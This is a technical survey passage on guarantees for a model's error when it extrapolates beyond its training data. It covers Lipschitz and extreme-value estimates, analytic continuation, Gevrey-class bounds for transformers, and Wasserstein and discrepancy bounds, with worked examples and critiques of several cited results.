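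Computing these bounds requires derivatives, which are hard to estimate from noisy data. Pfister and Bühlmann fit any standard regression method, group the fitted values using a random forest, and take the slopes from polynomials fitted to those groups. They prove that the plug-in bounds converge to the true ones if the estimates of f and its derivatives converge everywhere on the support and the samples fill the support.

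The procedure was tested on simulated data that satisfy the first-order assumption by construction. Each target was a piecewise linear function of the first feature, with four pieces between −2 and 2. The training data left out one of four intervals in every feature, and the slope on the missing piece matched the slope on one of the other three. Each combination of sample size (from 100 to 1,600) and number of features (2 or 8) had 50 datasets. The estimated bounds approached the true ones as samples increased when the underlying method was a random forest, a support vector machine or a neural network, but not when it was linear regression, which cannot fit a bent line. With 1,600 samples and 2 features, the assumption determined the target on the missing region in 22 of the 50 datasets and left a gap between the bounds in the other 28. The four methods made different predictions outside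 the support, but these differences disappeared when the predictions were replaced by the midpoint between the estimated bounds.

The simulations also compared the extrapolation score with distance to the nearest sample. Half of the test points lay inside the support. When Pfister and Bühlmann ranked the points by distance, the error rose sharply after the first 50%. Ranking by the score kept the error low for about the first 75%, because the score also identified points outside the support where the prediction was good.

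Two real datasets gave a harder test because they weren't constructed to satisfy the assumption. One task was to predict the dry mass of a tree's foliage from the area of its crown, and the other was to predict the age of abalone, a sea snail, from measurements such as length and weight. The prediction intervals were meant to contain 80% of outcomes. Pfister and Bühlmann cut each dataset into eight parts, either at random or in order of crown area or shell length, and predicted each part from the other seven. Standard intervals contained close to 80% of outcomes on the random parts but too few on some of the ordered parts. On those parts, the adjusted intervals avoided the shortfall but were somewhat too wide.

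They take this as evidence that the assumption holds in both datasets. The evidence is moderate, because only two of the eight ordered parts are at an end of the range, and the other six are gaps with training data on both sides. An interval that is too wide can also contain the right share of outcomes when the derivative condition is false. Pfister and Bühlmann themselves call the condition "uncheckable".

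### The target's steepness is visible only from below

Finding L_h and finding L_f are very different tasks. The model is a known formula, so its constant can be computed. Each layer of a neural network has a constant that we can calculate from its weights, and the product of these constants is an upper bound for the whole network. If ten layers each have a constant of 2, the product is 1,024. The true constant is often far smaller, because the directions one layer stretches most need not be those the next layer stretches most. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, say this bound is often very loose. Tighter methods exist, but Knuth and colleagues found that one of them could not handle their networks, the largest of which had a single hidden layer of 4,000 units.

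We have only observations of the target, not a formula for it. The slope between any two observed points is at most L_f, so the steepest observed slope is a lower limit on L_f, but a bound on the error needs an upper limit. For example, if f(x) = x² is observed without noise at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the steepest observed slope is 1.9, between the last two points. The true constant is 2 on the training interval and 2.4 on the interval from 0 to 1.2. Someone who used 1.9 would conclude that f(1.2) is at most 1.38, when it is 1.44.

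*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that no one can estimate an upper bound for the Lipschitz constant without sampling every input, because the constant is a maximum over the whole input space. It is possible to estimate a lower confidence bound, which is a number that the true constant exceeds with a chosen probability. The paper suggests using a lower bound with a deliberately low confidence level as an estimate that will often exceed the true constant. But changing the confidence level adds no information about unsampled inputs.

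The steepest slope is easy to miss, even within the sampled region. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out that a single pair of points can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large while the function is nearly flat everywhere else. The paper replaces this worst-case constant with an average one, which suits bounds on average error but helps little at a single query, since the query may be in the steep part.

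Estimating the Lipschitz constant L from samples gets harder as the number of dimensions d grows. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) proves this for any function, and estimates L by rounding the steepest observed slope up to the next value on a fixed grid. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) shows that, in the worst case, the chance that no pair among n uniform random samples gives L to within a tolerance τ is at most 3·exp(−nκτ^(2d−1)), where κ depends on d. To keep this bound fixed, n has to grow like (1/τ)^(2d−1). For τ = 0.1, that factor is 10 in one dimension and 10^11 in six.

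Noise can cause the opposite problem, because the slope between two nearly identical inputs can be enormous if their outputs differ by even a little noise. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) allows for noise of a known maximum size in both inputs and outputs. Its guarantee relies on a result that requires only (1/ε) ln(1/δ) samples, or 60 for ε = δ = 0.05. With probability at least 95%, the estimated limit then holds for all but 5% of cases drawn from the sampling distribution. The paper concludes that the estimate will be close to the true constant with enough data, but this requires a further assumption, since the remaining 5% may exceed the limit by any amount and a different distribution may produce mostly such cases.

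### Estimating a maximum from samples

Statisticians use *extreme value theory* to estimate a maximum that no sample has reached. The theory describes the largest of many independent random draws. If the distribution of this largest value, suitably rescaled, converges as the number of draws grows, the limit must belong to one of three families. One of them, the reverse Weibull family, has a finite upper endpoint. If the largest slopes in repeated samples follow a reverse Weibull distribution, its upper endpoint is an estimate of the Lipschitz constant.

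Weng and colleagues used this idea to build CLEVER, a robustness score for image classifiers. It estimates how much an image must change before the classifier changes its answer. Let g be the classifier's score for its current answer minus its score for a rival answer. The classifier can switch to the rival answer only when g falls to 0. If g has Lipschitz constant L near the image, this takes a change of at least g/L, so underestimating L makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

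To estimate L around one image, they drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points near it and computed the steepness of g at each point. They kept the largest value from each batch, fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima, and took its upper end as L. Nearly all the fits passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. Estimating L for a network is easier than finding the constant of an unknown target, because anyone can compute a network's steepness at any input.

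A valid lower bound can't be larger than an alteration already known to work. Weng and colleagues tested the CLEVER score against two attack algorithms, which search for small alterations that change the answer. The score was larger than an alteration found by an attack on at most 4% of images for MobileNet and ResNet-50, and on up to 25% for Inception-v3, though the excess for Inception-v3 was fairly small. An older method, which uses slopes between pairs of points, did much worse. On one small network for handwritten digits, an attack succeeded with an average alteration of 2.377, while CLEVER estimated the minimum at 1.257 and the older method estimated it at 9.947.

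Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a rounding step in front of an ordinary, fragile network. Rounding turns the input into a staircase, which is flat except at the jumps. Random points almost surely land on the flat parts, so every sampled slope is 0 and the CLEVER score indicates perfect robustness, even though the network is as fragile as before. The theory requires a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very short, steep ramps. The function is then Lipschitz, and shortening the ramps makes the chance of sampling any of them arbitrarily small.

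He added that computers produce such staircases unintentionally, because they store numbers with limited precision. Parts of a network can saturate until their computed slope is exactly 0. The method gives no warning when this happens, so a user with a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate failed.

In reply, Weng, Zhang and colleagues combined the score with a technique that substitutes a usable slope for a step that has none, and tested it on a 121-layer network (*On Extensions of CLEVER*, 2018). They also derived a second-order version for twice-differentiable classifiers. The substitution handles a rounding step that the user knows about, and Goodfellow had already granted that reasonable estimates might be possible in that case. It does not help with unsuspected steep regions, which are the main worry for an unknown target. A fit to the sampled slopes can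 be excellent even when no sample falls in a narrow, steep region.

### Planning inside a trusted region

Knuth and colleagues apply extreme value theory to an error function that includes an unknown target. In their setting, robot control, the target f takes a robot's current state and a control command and returns the robot's next state, and a neural network g approximates f. They want to use g to plan a path that the real robot can follow safely.

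The method needs the Lipschitz constant L_e of the error f − g. To estimate it, the method collects new independent samples of the true dynamics, computes the slopes of the error between pairs of samples, and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest slope from each batch of pairs. For a safety margin, it uses the upper end of a confidence interval for the distribution's upper limit, which should exceed the true constant with probability 0.975. The method uses three such constants, one for the error and two for parts of g, so the stated probability that the whole guarantee holds is 0.975³, or about 93%. This figure is exact only as the number of pairs per batch approaches infinity.

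The *trusted region* consists of all points within a radius r of selected training points. Inside it, the error of g is at most ε = L_e·b_T + e_T. Knuth and colleagues enlarge r until it exceeds ε, which requires L_e below 1. With e_T = 0.1 and L_e = 0.2, for example, any radius above 0.125 works. A planned point within r − ε of one of these training points is at least ε from the region's boundary, so the error from one step cannot carry the robot out of the region.

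Errors could still accumulate over many steps, so after each step the controller measures the robot's actual state and chooses the command that, according to g, would return it to the planned path at the next step. This keeps the robot within ε of the plan throughout. The proof assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, that the robot has at least as many controls as state variables, and that a suitable command exists at every step, which the planner checks in advance.

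The method was tested in simulation on a simple two-dimensional system, a quadrotor drone, and a robot arm with seven joints, and compared with a similar planner that ignores the trusted region.

| System | Guaranteed limit ε | Largest deviation from the plan | Largest deviation, ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.21 |
| Quadrotor | 0.134 | about 0.01 | 153.26 |
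| Robot arm | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.265 |

In separate tests with obstacles, the quadrotor completed 500 planned flights and the arm completed 20 planned movements, all without a collision. The arm's largest deviation in those tests was 0.107, close to its limit of 0.111.

The comparison is strong evidence that leaving the region near the data is dangerous and that staying in it works well for these systems. It is weaker evidence for the 93% figure, because that probability concerns the random samples used to estimate the constants, and all 500 flights relied on the same estimates. If an estimate had been too low, all the flights would have shared the error, and they might still have avoided the places where it mattered. For the comparison in the table, the estimate for the arm came from only 275 samples, although the theory concerns the limit of very many samples.

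The method also requires measuring the true dynamics throughout the trusted region. In the running example, that would mean measuring f at random points of an interval that includes 1.2. Where such measurements are impossible, the method gives no guarantee, and the planner keeps the robot away.

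## What analytic functions allow and why extrapolating them is unstable

### Exact values leave no room for a bump

The bump that ruled out every guarantee was infinitely differentiable but not analytic. All its derivatives are 0 at x = 1, so its power series there is 0, yet the bump is positive immediately to the right of 1. An analytic function equals its power series near every point, so one with the same derivatives at 1 would also be 0 immediately to the right of 1.

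Suppose two analytic functions agree on the interval from 0 to 1, and let d be their difference. Every derivative of d at 1 is 0, so its power series at 1 is 0, and d must be 0 for some distance beyond 1. The same argument applies at the end of that stretch, so d stays 0 as long as both functions remain analytic. The exact values of an analytic function on the training interval, or on any shorter piece of it, therefore determine its value at 1.2.

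In the running example, however, the model gives f only to within 0.01. To see how much this matters, take the Chebyshev polynomials, which are defined for t between −1 and 1 by

T_n(t) = cos(n · arccos t).

Each T_n is a polynomial of degree n. For example, T₂(t) = 2t² − 1. Between −1 and 1 it oscillates without leaving the range from −1 to 1, but beyond t = 1 it grows quickly:

T_n(t) = (ζⁿ + ζ⁻ⁿ)/2, where ζ = t + √(t² − 1).

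Setting t = 2x − 1 moves the polynomial to the training interval, and the query x = 1.2 becomes t = 1.4. At that point ζ = 1.4 + √(1.4² − 1) ≈ 2.38, so each extra degree multiplies the value by about 2.4. If the error function is 0.01 · T₁₀(2x − 1), the model is within 0.01 of the target throughout the training interval. At x = 1.2 it is wrong by about 29, and the error grows to about 170,000 if the degree is 20 instead of 10.

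A more accurate model would not solve the problem. Even if the training error must be at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a polynomial of high enough degree can meet that limit and still reach any chosen height at 1.2. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves for very general regions of the complex plane that values known with any error, however small, imply no bound outside the set where they are known.

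### A limit in the complex plane

To get a bound, we have to exclude the fast-growing polynomials, usually by limiting the size of e at complex inputs. We can evaluate a power series at complex numbers as well as real ones, so an analytic function on the interval extends to a region of the complex plane around it. The convenient regions are *Bernstein ellipses*. In the variable t, the ellipse with parameter ρ has its foci at −1 and 1, and its semi-axes add up to ρ. It reaches (ρ + 1/ρ)/2 along the real axis. For ρ = 5 that is 2.6, so in the original variable the ellipse runs from −0.8 to 1.8 along the real axis.

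If |e| is at most δ on the interval and at most M in the ellipse, then at a real point x inside the ellipse but beyond the interval

|e(x)| ≤ δ^(1−α) · M^α, where α = log ζ / log ρ.

The proof substitutes t = (w + 1/w)/2. The circle |w| = 1 then corresponds to the interval, the circle |w| = ρ to the edge of the ellipse, and the query to w = ζ. For each circle between these two, we plot the logarithm of the analytic function's largest absolute value against the logarithm of the radius. By Hadamard's three-circles theorem, this curve never rises above the straight line joining its ends. Here the line runs from log δ to log M, and the query lies a fraction α of the way along it.

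For δ = 0.01, M = 1 and ρ = 5, α is about 0.54 and the bound on |e(1.2)| is about 0.12. The bound can't be improved much, because the error function 0.01 · T₃ meets both limits and reaches 0.068 at 1.2. The table shows how the bound changes for higher degrees if M is the true maximum in the ellipse.

| Degree n of the error function 0.01 · T_n | Error at 1.2 | Largest size M in the ellipse | Bound at 1.2 |
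|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.068 | 0.63 | 0.093 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 15.6 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 29 | 49,000 | 40 |
| 20 | 170,000 | 4.8 × 10¹¹ | 230,000 |

All four error functions are within 0.01 of zero on the training interval, so measurements with an error of 0.01 can't distinguish them from zero or from each other. The bound is close to the true value in every row, but only because M is correct, and M has to come from a source other than these measurements.

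The ellipse must also contain the query, which requires ρ > ζ. A function can be analytic at every real number and still fail this condition. For example, f(x) = 1/(1 + 100(x − 0.5)²) becomes infinite at the complex inputs 0.5 ± 0.1i. The largest ellipse that avoids these two points extends only to about 1.01 on the real axis, so the inequality gives no bound for f at 1.2.

Since e = f − h, the model must also be analytic and bounded in the ellipse, which can be checked from its formula. A network of piecewise linear units fails this condition because it has corners. A tanh unit, which computes tanh(wx + b), is analytic on the real line but becomes infinite at complex inputs a distance π/(2|w|) from that line, so large weights can put these points close to the interval.

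### How many digits survive

Trefethen shows that if we know a bounded analytic function to some number of digits on the interval, a fraction 1 − α of those digits remains valid at the query. In the running example this fraction is 0.46, so two correct digits on the interval leave slightly less than one at the query. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 at 1.2, we would need a training error of about 0.00005.

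For example, Trefethen used Chebfun, a software system that represents functions by polynomials, to approximate log(1 + x²) on the interval from −1 to 1. The resulting polynomial has degree 38 and is accurate to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ on that interval. When he evaluated it at the complex number i/2, well away from the interval, the error was about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, so roughly half of the digits were still correct.

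Trefethen calls the bounded problem well-posed but infinitely ill-conditioned. The error at the query goes to 0 as the error on the interval does, but the ratio of the first error to the second has no upper limit. As δ falls from 0.01 to 10⁻⁶, the bound at 1.2 falls from 0.12 to 0.0017, while its ratio to δ rises from 12 to 1,700. Trefethen proves that the ratio can stay finite only in trivial cases, where the region in which the function is bounded leaves out no open part of the complex plane.

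Even so, under the analytic bound, we can make the error at 1.2 as small as we like by making the model accurate enough in training. Limits on slope and curvature don't guarantee this. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the earlier curvature bound is still 0.04, because an error function with limited curvature can start to bend exactly where the data end.

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the shape of the region. Trefethen also considers a function that is analytic and bounded along a strip of width 2 but known only at the strip's end. The number of correct digits falls exponentially with distance from that end. At a distance of 2π it is about 15,000 times smaller, so getting three correct digits there would take about 45,000 at the start. The classical textbook method, which moves along the strip from one power series to the next, divides the number of digits by about 26 million over the same distance.

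### Extrapolating from noisy samples

The inequality limits the error of an existing model. Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, ask how best to construct the extrapolation. They assume that f is analytic with |f| ≤ Q in the ellipse with parameter ρ, and that the data are N + 1 equally spaced samples of f, each with an error of at most δ. This setting also suits a network with corners, because its outputs can again serve as inexact measurements of f, and only f has to be analytic.

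They fit a polynomial of degree n by least squares. Leaving out the higher-degree terms of f causes an error of roughly Q(ζ/ρ)ⁿ at the query, which shrinks as n grows. The errors in the samples contribute roughly δζⁿ, which grows. The two are equal at

n = log(Q/δ) / log ρ.

For Q = 1, δ = 0.01 and ρ = 5 this gives 2.9, which rounds down to a degree of 2. A higher degree would mostly amplify the errors in the samples. The method also needs the degree n to be below √N/2, because a polynomial of higher degree fitted to equally spaced points can oscillate wildly near the ends of the interval. Here 34 samples are enough.

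The error of this extrapolation is at most

C · Q/(1 − ζ/ρ) · (δ/Q)^(1−α),

where C grows only like a power of log(1/δ). This has the same exponent as the interpolation inequality, with an extra factor of about 1.9C in the running example. Additional samples don't reduce it if the errors in them can be arranged in the worst possible way. If the errors are independent random noise, they average out, and the extrapolation improves like 1/√N.

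Demanet and Townsend also prove that no other method, polynomial or not, can do better as δ shrinks. They construct a function that stays within δ of 0 on the interval and departs from 0 outside it at the same rate as their upper bound. At the edge of the ellipse, the error can no longer be controlled, because f may become infinite just beyond it.

A function that is analytic and bounded in the whole complex plane is constant, so if a model's error is such a function and is at most 0.01 in training, it is at most 0.01 everywhere. *Stable soft extrapolation of entire functions* (Batenkov, Demanet and Mhaskar, 2018) treats the more useful case in which the function may grow, but only at a limited rate. It shows how to extrapolate such functions beyond any fixed ellipse if the measurement error is small enough.

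### Many inputs at once

*Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) extends this theory to functions of many variables. The training inputs are spread evenly over a cube in which every coordinate runs from −1 to 1. The test distribution can be any distribution on a larger box, where coordinate i runs from −ω_i to ω_i, even one that puts all its probability outside the training cube.

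They start from a simple inequality. For a class of models, let Δ be the largest possible ratio between how much two models differ anywhere in the test box and their root-mean-square difference in training. Let h be the trained model and g any other model in the class. By the triangle inequality,

largest test error of h ≤ largest test error of g + Δ · (training difference between g and h).

Δ multiplies the training difference, so the test error can go to 0 if the class contains good approximations of f and Δ doesn't grow too fast. A bound that instead adds a distance between P and Q to the training error never falls below that distance. However, Δ can be huge. In the running example, it is at least 2,900 for polynomials of degree up to 10, as the Chebyshev polynomial shows.

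The functions they consider are *holomorphic*, the usual word for analytic functions of complex inputs. Each variable i has a price b_i, and there is a total budget B. The function must extend to every product of Bernstein ellipses, one for each variable, whose parameters satisfy

Σ b_i · [(ρ_i + 1/ρ_i)/2 − 1] ≤ B,

and it may not exceed 1 in size there. The bracket is the distance by which an ellipse reaches past the end of the interval. A small b_i means that the function stays well behaved far out in variable i.

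The central condition ties the size of the test box to this budget. Choose a number p between 0 and 1 and write ζ(ω) = ω + √(ω² − 1). The condition is

Σ b_i · [ζ(ω_i)^(2/p − 1) − 1] < B,

together with a requirement that the products b_i · ζ(ω_i)^(2/p − 1) decrease quickly enough as i grows. With m noiseless training samples, the error anywhere in the test box is then, with high probability, at most a constant times m^(1 − 1/p), up to logarithmic factors. A smaller p means faster learning but a smaller box.

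For example, when p = 1/2, the error falls like 1/m. If every coordinate may extend to the same ω, the condition becomes (ζ(ω)³ − 1) · Σ b_i < B. When B is seven times Σ b_i, ω can be anything below 1.25, so every input can go almost 25% beyond its training range. When B equals Σ b_i, the limit is 1.027.

Adcock and colleagues call their main finding a "blessing of high dimensionality". With one variable, raising the polynomial's degree reduces the error inside the training interval exponentially, but it also makes extrapolation exponentially less stable, since Δ can be as large as nζ(ω)ⁿ. Δ stays moderate only if the degree grows no faster than logarithmically, which slows the error's decay from exponential to a power. With very many variables, the error inside the training cube already falls only like a power of m. Extrapolating to a permitted cube preserves that power, and no method can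 improve on it in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

Some coordinates can even go arbitrarily far outside the training range. Suppose b_i = c/i³ for a small enough c, and let coordinate i extend to 1 + √i, so that the hundredth input can reach 11 although it never exceeded 1 in training. The theorem gives rates arbitrarily close to m^(−0.75), compared with m^(−2) inside the cube. This works because later variables affect the function less and less. Adding a variable with as much influence as the others doesn't help, so the benefit comes from the decreasing influence rather than from the dimension itself.

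In one variable, the condition is far from the best possible. For the running example with ρ = 5, it gives an error that decreases only as k^(−0.05) if Δ can be as large as √k. A direct calculation for one variable, which Adcock and colleagues also present, gives about k^(−0.43).

Their result is consistent with Trefethen on ill-conditioning. The noise term in the bound grows with the combined size of the errors in all the samples. If each sample can be wrong by up to χ, the smallest error that can be guaranteed is proportional to a fractional power of χ, such as χ^(2/3) when p = 1/2.

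### Tests on formulas and fluids

Adcock and colleagues first tested polynomials on a product of simple fractions with 8 or 32 variables, a function whose behavior at complex inputs they know exactly. Their theory predicts convergence in a cube only for ω up to 1.343, but in 32 dimensions the error also fell like a power of m when ω was 1.6 and 1.8. They conclude that the condition may be stricter than necessary, though a single function can do better than the worst case in its class.

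They then trained ordinary tanh networks with 15 hidden layers on engineering formulas, using between 10 and 1,280 samples. One formula, the wing-weight function, has ten inputs. With the training ranges rescaled to [−1, 1], the function is holomorphic in a box whose limits vary by input. The fifth input can extend only to 2.1 and the fourth to 9, while the tenth has no limit, so they cut it off at 10. The test boxes extended a fixed fraction of the way from the training cube to these limits. For every fraction they tried, the test error fell like a power of m, but it fell more slowly for larger boxes.

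Two other formulas, for an electrical circuit and a piston, show how much slower learning becomes. Each entry is the fitted power q in an error that falls like m^(−q).

| Function | Inputs | q inside the training cube | q in a larger cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 6 | 0.40 | 0.19 (ω = 1.3) |
| Piston | 7 | 0.44 | 0.21 (ω = 1.4) |

At these rates, increasing the number of samples from 10 to 1,280 divides the circuit error by about 7 inside the training cube and by about 2.5 in the larger cube.

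In the Navier–Stokes experiment, a Fourier neural operator, a type of network that maps functions to functions, predicted a fluid's vorticity (its local rotation) up to time 50 from its initial vorticity, at a Reynolds number of 1,000. A parameter controlled the smoothness of the random initial fields. It was 2.5 in training and lower in the tests, so the test fields were rougher than any in training. The error again fell like a power of m at every roughness, but more slowly as the parameter approached 1. Another operator, trained on smooth random materials in a problem about flow through a porous medium, also kept improving on materials made of sharply separated pieces, although slowly.

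In both the wing-weight and the Navier–Stokes tests, the squared error was well below the Wasserstein distance between training and test inputs. Adcock and colleagues take this as evidence that bounds based on such distances are too pessimistic. The comparison is only suggestive, because those bounds multiply the distance by a constant that depends on how steep the functions are.

None of these experiments used the estimators from the theorems. The theorem's polynomial estimator is impractical because it requires solving a separate fitting problem for every permitted set of terms. The theorem for networks restricts the hidden weights to certain values so that the network behaves like a polynomial. Both constructions also depend on the test box, whereas the networks in the experiments were trained without information about it. The Navier–Stokes inputs were Gaussian random fields, which the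 theory doesn't cover because their values are unbounded. The experiments show that useful extrapolation occurs on problems of this kind, but they don't confirm the theorem's rates for the networks that people use.

### What one must know about the target

To apply the theorem, a user needs a box that is certain to contain the test inputs. The fitting procedure doesn't need the values of b_i or B, which helps when the target is a black box. The guarantee does, because they determine whether the condition holds and how large the constant in front of the rate is. Without a value for that constant, the theorem gives the rate at which the error eventually falls, but not the size of the error for 1,280 samples.

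This knowledge is available in parts of science and engineering. Mathematicians have proved that the solutions of many differential equations, including several models of diffusion and heat flow, are holomorphic in their parameters. Someone who trains a network to replace a slow solver for such an equation can derive the complex region from the equation. For a target like a patient's response to a drug, there is usually no such equation. Noisy data can't replace an equation, because the zero function and 0.01 · T₁₀ look the same in training but have very different limits M.

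### Gevrey smoothness and language models

Between the infinitely differentiable functions and the analytic ones lie the *Gevrey classes*. A function of one variable belongs to the class Gˢ, for s at least 1, if on any closed and bounded region its n-th derivative is at most

C · Rⁿ · (n!)ˢ

for some constants C and R. For s = 1 these are the analytic functions. Any larger s admits bumps, and the bump exp(−1/(x − 1)) belongs to G². So for s above 1, even exact values on an interval no longer determine a function elsewhere.

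Wang, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes*, use these classes to bound the error of transformers, the networks behind large language models. They place the Gevrey condition on the model and require only that the target have a finite Lipschitz constant L. If the mean squared error in training is at most ε, and the test distribution is at Wasserstein distance d from the training distribution, their theorem puts the mean squared test error at no more than

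6A² · exp(−C · d^(−1/(s+1)) · log(1/d)) + 3ε + 3L²d²,

where A and C depend on the model. The first term would be remarkable, because it vanishes faster than any power of d as d shrinks.

For language, this means treating a prompt as a point in a continuous space and the right continuation as a function of that point with limited steepness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out tokenization and the random choice of each next word. The steepness condition is also demanding, since inserting "not" can reverse the right answer. The Gevrey condition is much easier to meet, because the formula of a transformer with smooth components guarantees it for any task.

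The theorem is false in the April 2025 version of the paper. A counterexample is the model h(x) = x with a target of 0 everywhere, all training inputs at 0 and all test inputs at d. The training error and L are both 0 and the squared test error is d², but for small d the bound is far smaller than d². The mistake is in a lemma about how much a Gevrey function can change over a short distance, which holds only for constant functions. Its proof expands the function in a Taylor series and treats the remainder after N terms as the whole change.

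The experiments could not have exposed this. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on numerical tasks. In one task, it received four numbers and had to return their average and the square of that average. The numbers' fractional parts were below 0.5 in training and at least 0.5 in the tests, and the test ranges moved upward in six steps. In another, a version of GPT-2 that reads single numbers instead of words had to continue sequences in which each step adds a hidden value and applies a function with a corner. The tests used new combinations of the hidden values, or the old values scaled up or down by 5% to 50%. In both tasks, the error increased with the size of the shift.

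The theoretical curves also increase, which the paper presents as agreement, but their constants were "chosen solely to highlight the asymptotic shape of the upper bound". No experiment measures s or compares a smoother model with a less smooth one, so none of them tests whether Gevrey smoothness matters. In the averaging task, the estimated distances run from 2 to 22, while the proof of the lemma covers only distances up to 1. The task is still a useful warning, because GPT-2 became less accurate as the numbers left the training range even though the target is a polynomial, which is analytic on the whole complex plane.

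Replacing the faulty lemma with a Lipschitz constant for the model gives a valid bound in terms of the average squared distance the inputs move. This bound does not depend on Gevrey smoothness.

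## Bounds on average error when the distribution moves a known distance

### The cost of moving probability

With a limit on slope, we can bound the error at one query by starting from one training input. To bound an average error, we can pair every test input with a training input and apply the same limit to each pair.

We can picture the training distribution P as a pile of sand to be reshaped into the test distribution Q. A *transport plan* specifies how much sand goes from each place to each other place. The *Wasserstein distance* W(P, Q) is the smallest average distance a grain travels under any plan.

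Suppose the target function is the same for old and new inputs, and the size of the error changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the cheapest plan moves a grain from x to x′, then

|e(x′)| ≤ |e(x)| + L · |x′ − x|.

Now average over all the grains. Their starting points follow P and their end points follow Q, so

average test error ≤ average training error + L · W(P, Q).

If the target and the model have Lipschitz constants L_f and L_h, then L is at most L_f + L_h.

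For the running example, let P be uniform between 0 and 1 and let Q be uniform between 0 and 1.2. One plan stretches the pile by moving each x to 1.2x. A grain at x travels 0.2x, which is 0.1 on average. No plan is cheaper, because the average input has to rise from 0.5 to 0.6. With both slope limits equal to 2, as before, the average test error is at most

0.01 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.41.

This bound is loose in the example. By a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, some function with Lipschitz constant L has averages under P and Q that differ by exactly L · W, but here that function must rise with slope 4 all the way from 0 to 1.2. Since error can't be negative, an error that rose this way would average at least 2 on the training interval. If the error averages 0.01 on the training interval and its slope is at most 4, its test average can be at most about 0.12. If the error is at most 0.01 at every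 training input, applying the pointwise bound to each test input and averaging gives a bound of 0.077.

The bound of 0.41 on average error also does little to limit the error at 1.2 itself, because the average can be small even when the error is large on a small share of inputs. If Q instead puts all its probability on 1.2, that probability has to move an average distance of 0.7 from the training interval, and the bound rises to 2.81. The pointwise bound was lower, at 0.81, because it uses the distance from 1.2 to the nearest training input, which is 0.2.

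### The target's slope and the number of features

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) proposes a bound intended to let a user check every term. It multiplies the Wasserstein distance by two constants, one for how fast the loss changes with the prediction and one for the steepness of the model (its Lipschitz constant). The bound is false because it omits the steepness of the target. A model that always returns 0 has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so the paper's lemma implies that its test error cannot exceed its training error. But if the target is 0 up to 1 and then rises with slope 2, the training error is 0 and the average test error is about 0.033. The proof goes wrong by using the same label for the predictions at two different inputs.

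Hou, Kassraie and colleagues (2023), in *Instance-Dependent Generalization Bounds via Optimal Transport*, avoid a separate constant for the target by moving input–output pairs. The distance from (x, y) to (x′, y′) is |x′ − x| + |y′ − y|. Apart from terms for sampling error, the test error exceeds the training error by at most the product of the distance between the training and test distributions, the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and the larger of 1 and L_h. The bound also covers concept shift, since a change in the outputs adds to the distance. In the running example, stretching the inputs can change the outputs by another 0.2 on average, so the distance can be 0.3 and the bound 0.01 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.61. The target's slope still affects the bound through the distance, which nobody can measure without test outputs.

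Wasserstein distances tend to grow with the number of features. Suppose an input has 100 independent features, and each one stretches from the range 0 to 1 to the range 0 to 1.2. The Wasserstein distance, based on straight-line distance between inputs, is then about 1.15, compared with 0.1 for a single feature. With the same slope limit of 4, the bound is 4.6.

Finite samples weaken the guarantee further, because the distance between a sample and the distribution it came from can shrink very slowly in many dimensions as the sample grows. The main sampling term in the bound of Hou and colleagues falls like N^(−1/(d+1)) for N examples with d features, so with 20 features, halving it takes about two million times as many examples. The term falls faster if the data lie on a surface of lower dimension.

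Hou and colleagues computed their bounds for small classification networks with two input features and no distribution shift. With 81,920 examples, using a single Lipschitz constant for the whole network gave a bound of 2.86 on the classification error, which is vacuous. Dividing the space into cells and using the network's steepness in each cell lowered the bound to 0.48. They state their result for shifted data using the single constant, but note that dividing the space into cells would also work there.

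### Comparing distributions by where models disagree

We can judge a shift in the inputs by whether it matters for the models under consideration, rather than by how far the inputs move. The three-term bound of Ben-David and colleagues uses this idea and follows from the triangle inequality.

Take a class of yes-or-no models, and let h* be the one with the smallest sum of training and test error, the joint error λ. If the trained model h is wrong on a test input, then either h* is also wrong there or the two models disagree. Therefore

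test error of h ≤ test error of h* + test disagreement between h and h*.

The discrepancy is the largest gap between P and Q in how often any two models of the class disagree. So the test disagreement is at most the training disagreement plus the discrepancy. On a training input, h and h* can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so the training disagreement is at most the sum of their training errors. Putting these steps together gives

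test error of h ≤ training error of h + discrepancy + λ.

The derivation needs no limit on slopes. It also doesn't need covariate shift, because a change in the labels only affects λ.

Choosing a class that makes one of the last two terms small can make the other large. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes the two extremes. A class with only the rules "always 0" and "always 1" has discrepancy 0 for any P and Q, but λ is large unless one of these rules happens to be good. With a class of every possible rule, λ is 0 as long as the labels follow one function, but the discrepancy is 1 if P and Q don't overlap.

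The same argument applies to the size of a numerical error. In the running example, let the class contain all functions with slope at most 2 and outputs between 0 and 1. The target belongs to the class, so λ is 0. The discrepancy is about 0.15, and the average test error is at most 0.16. Without the limit on outputs, the discrepancy would be 0.4, or four times the Wasserstein distance, and the bound would again be 0.41.

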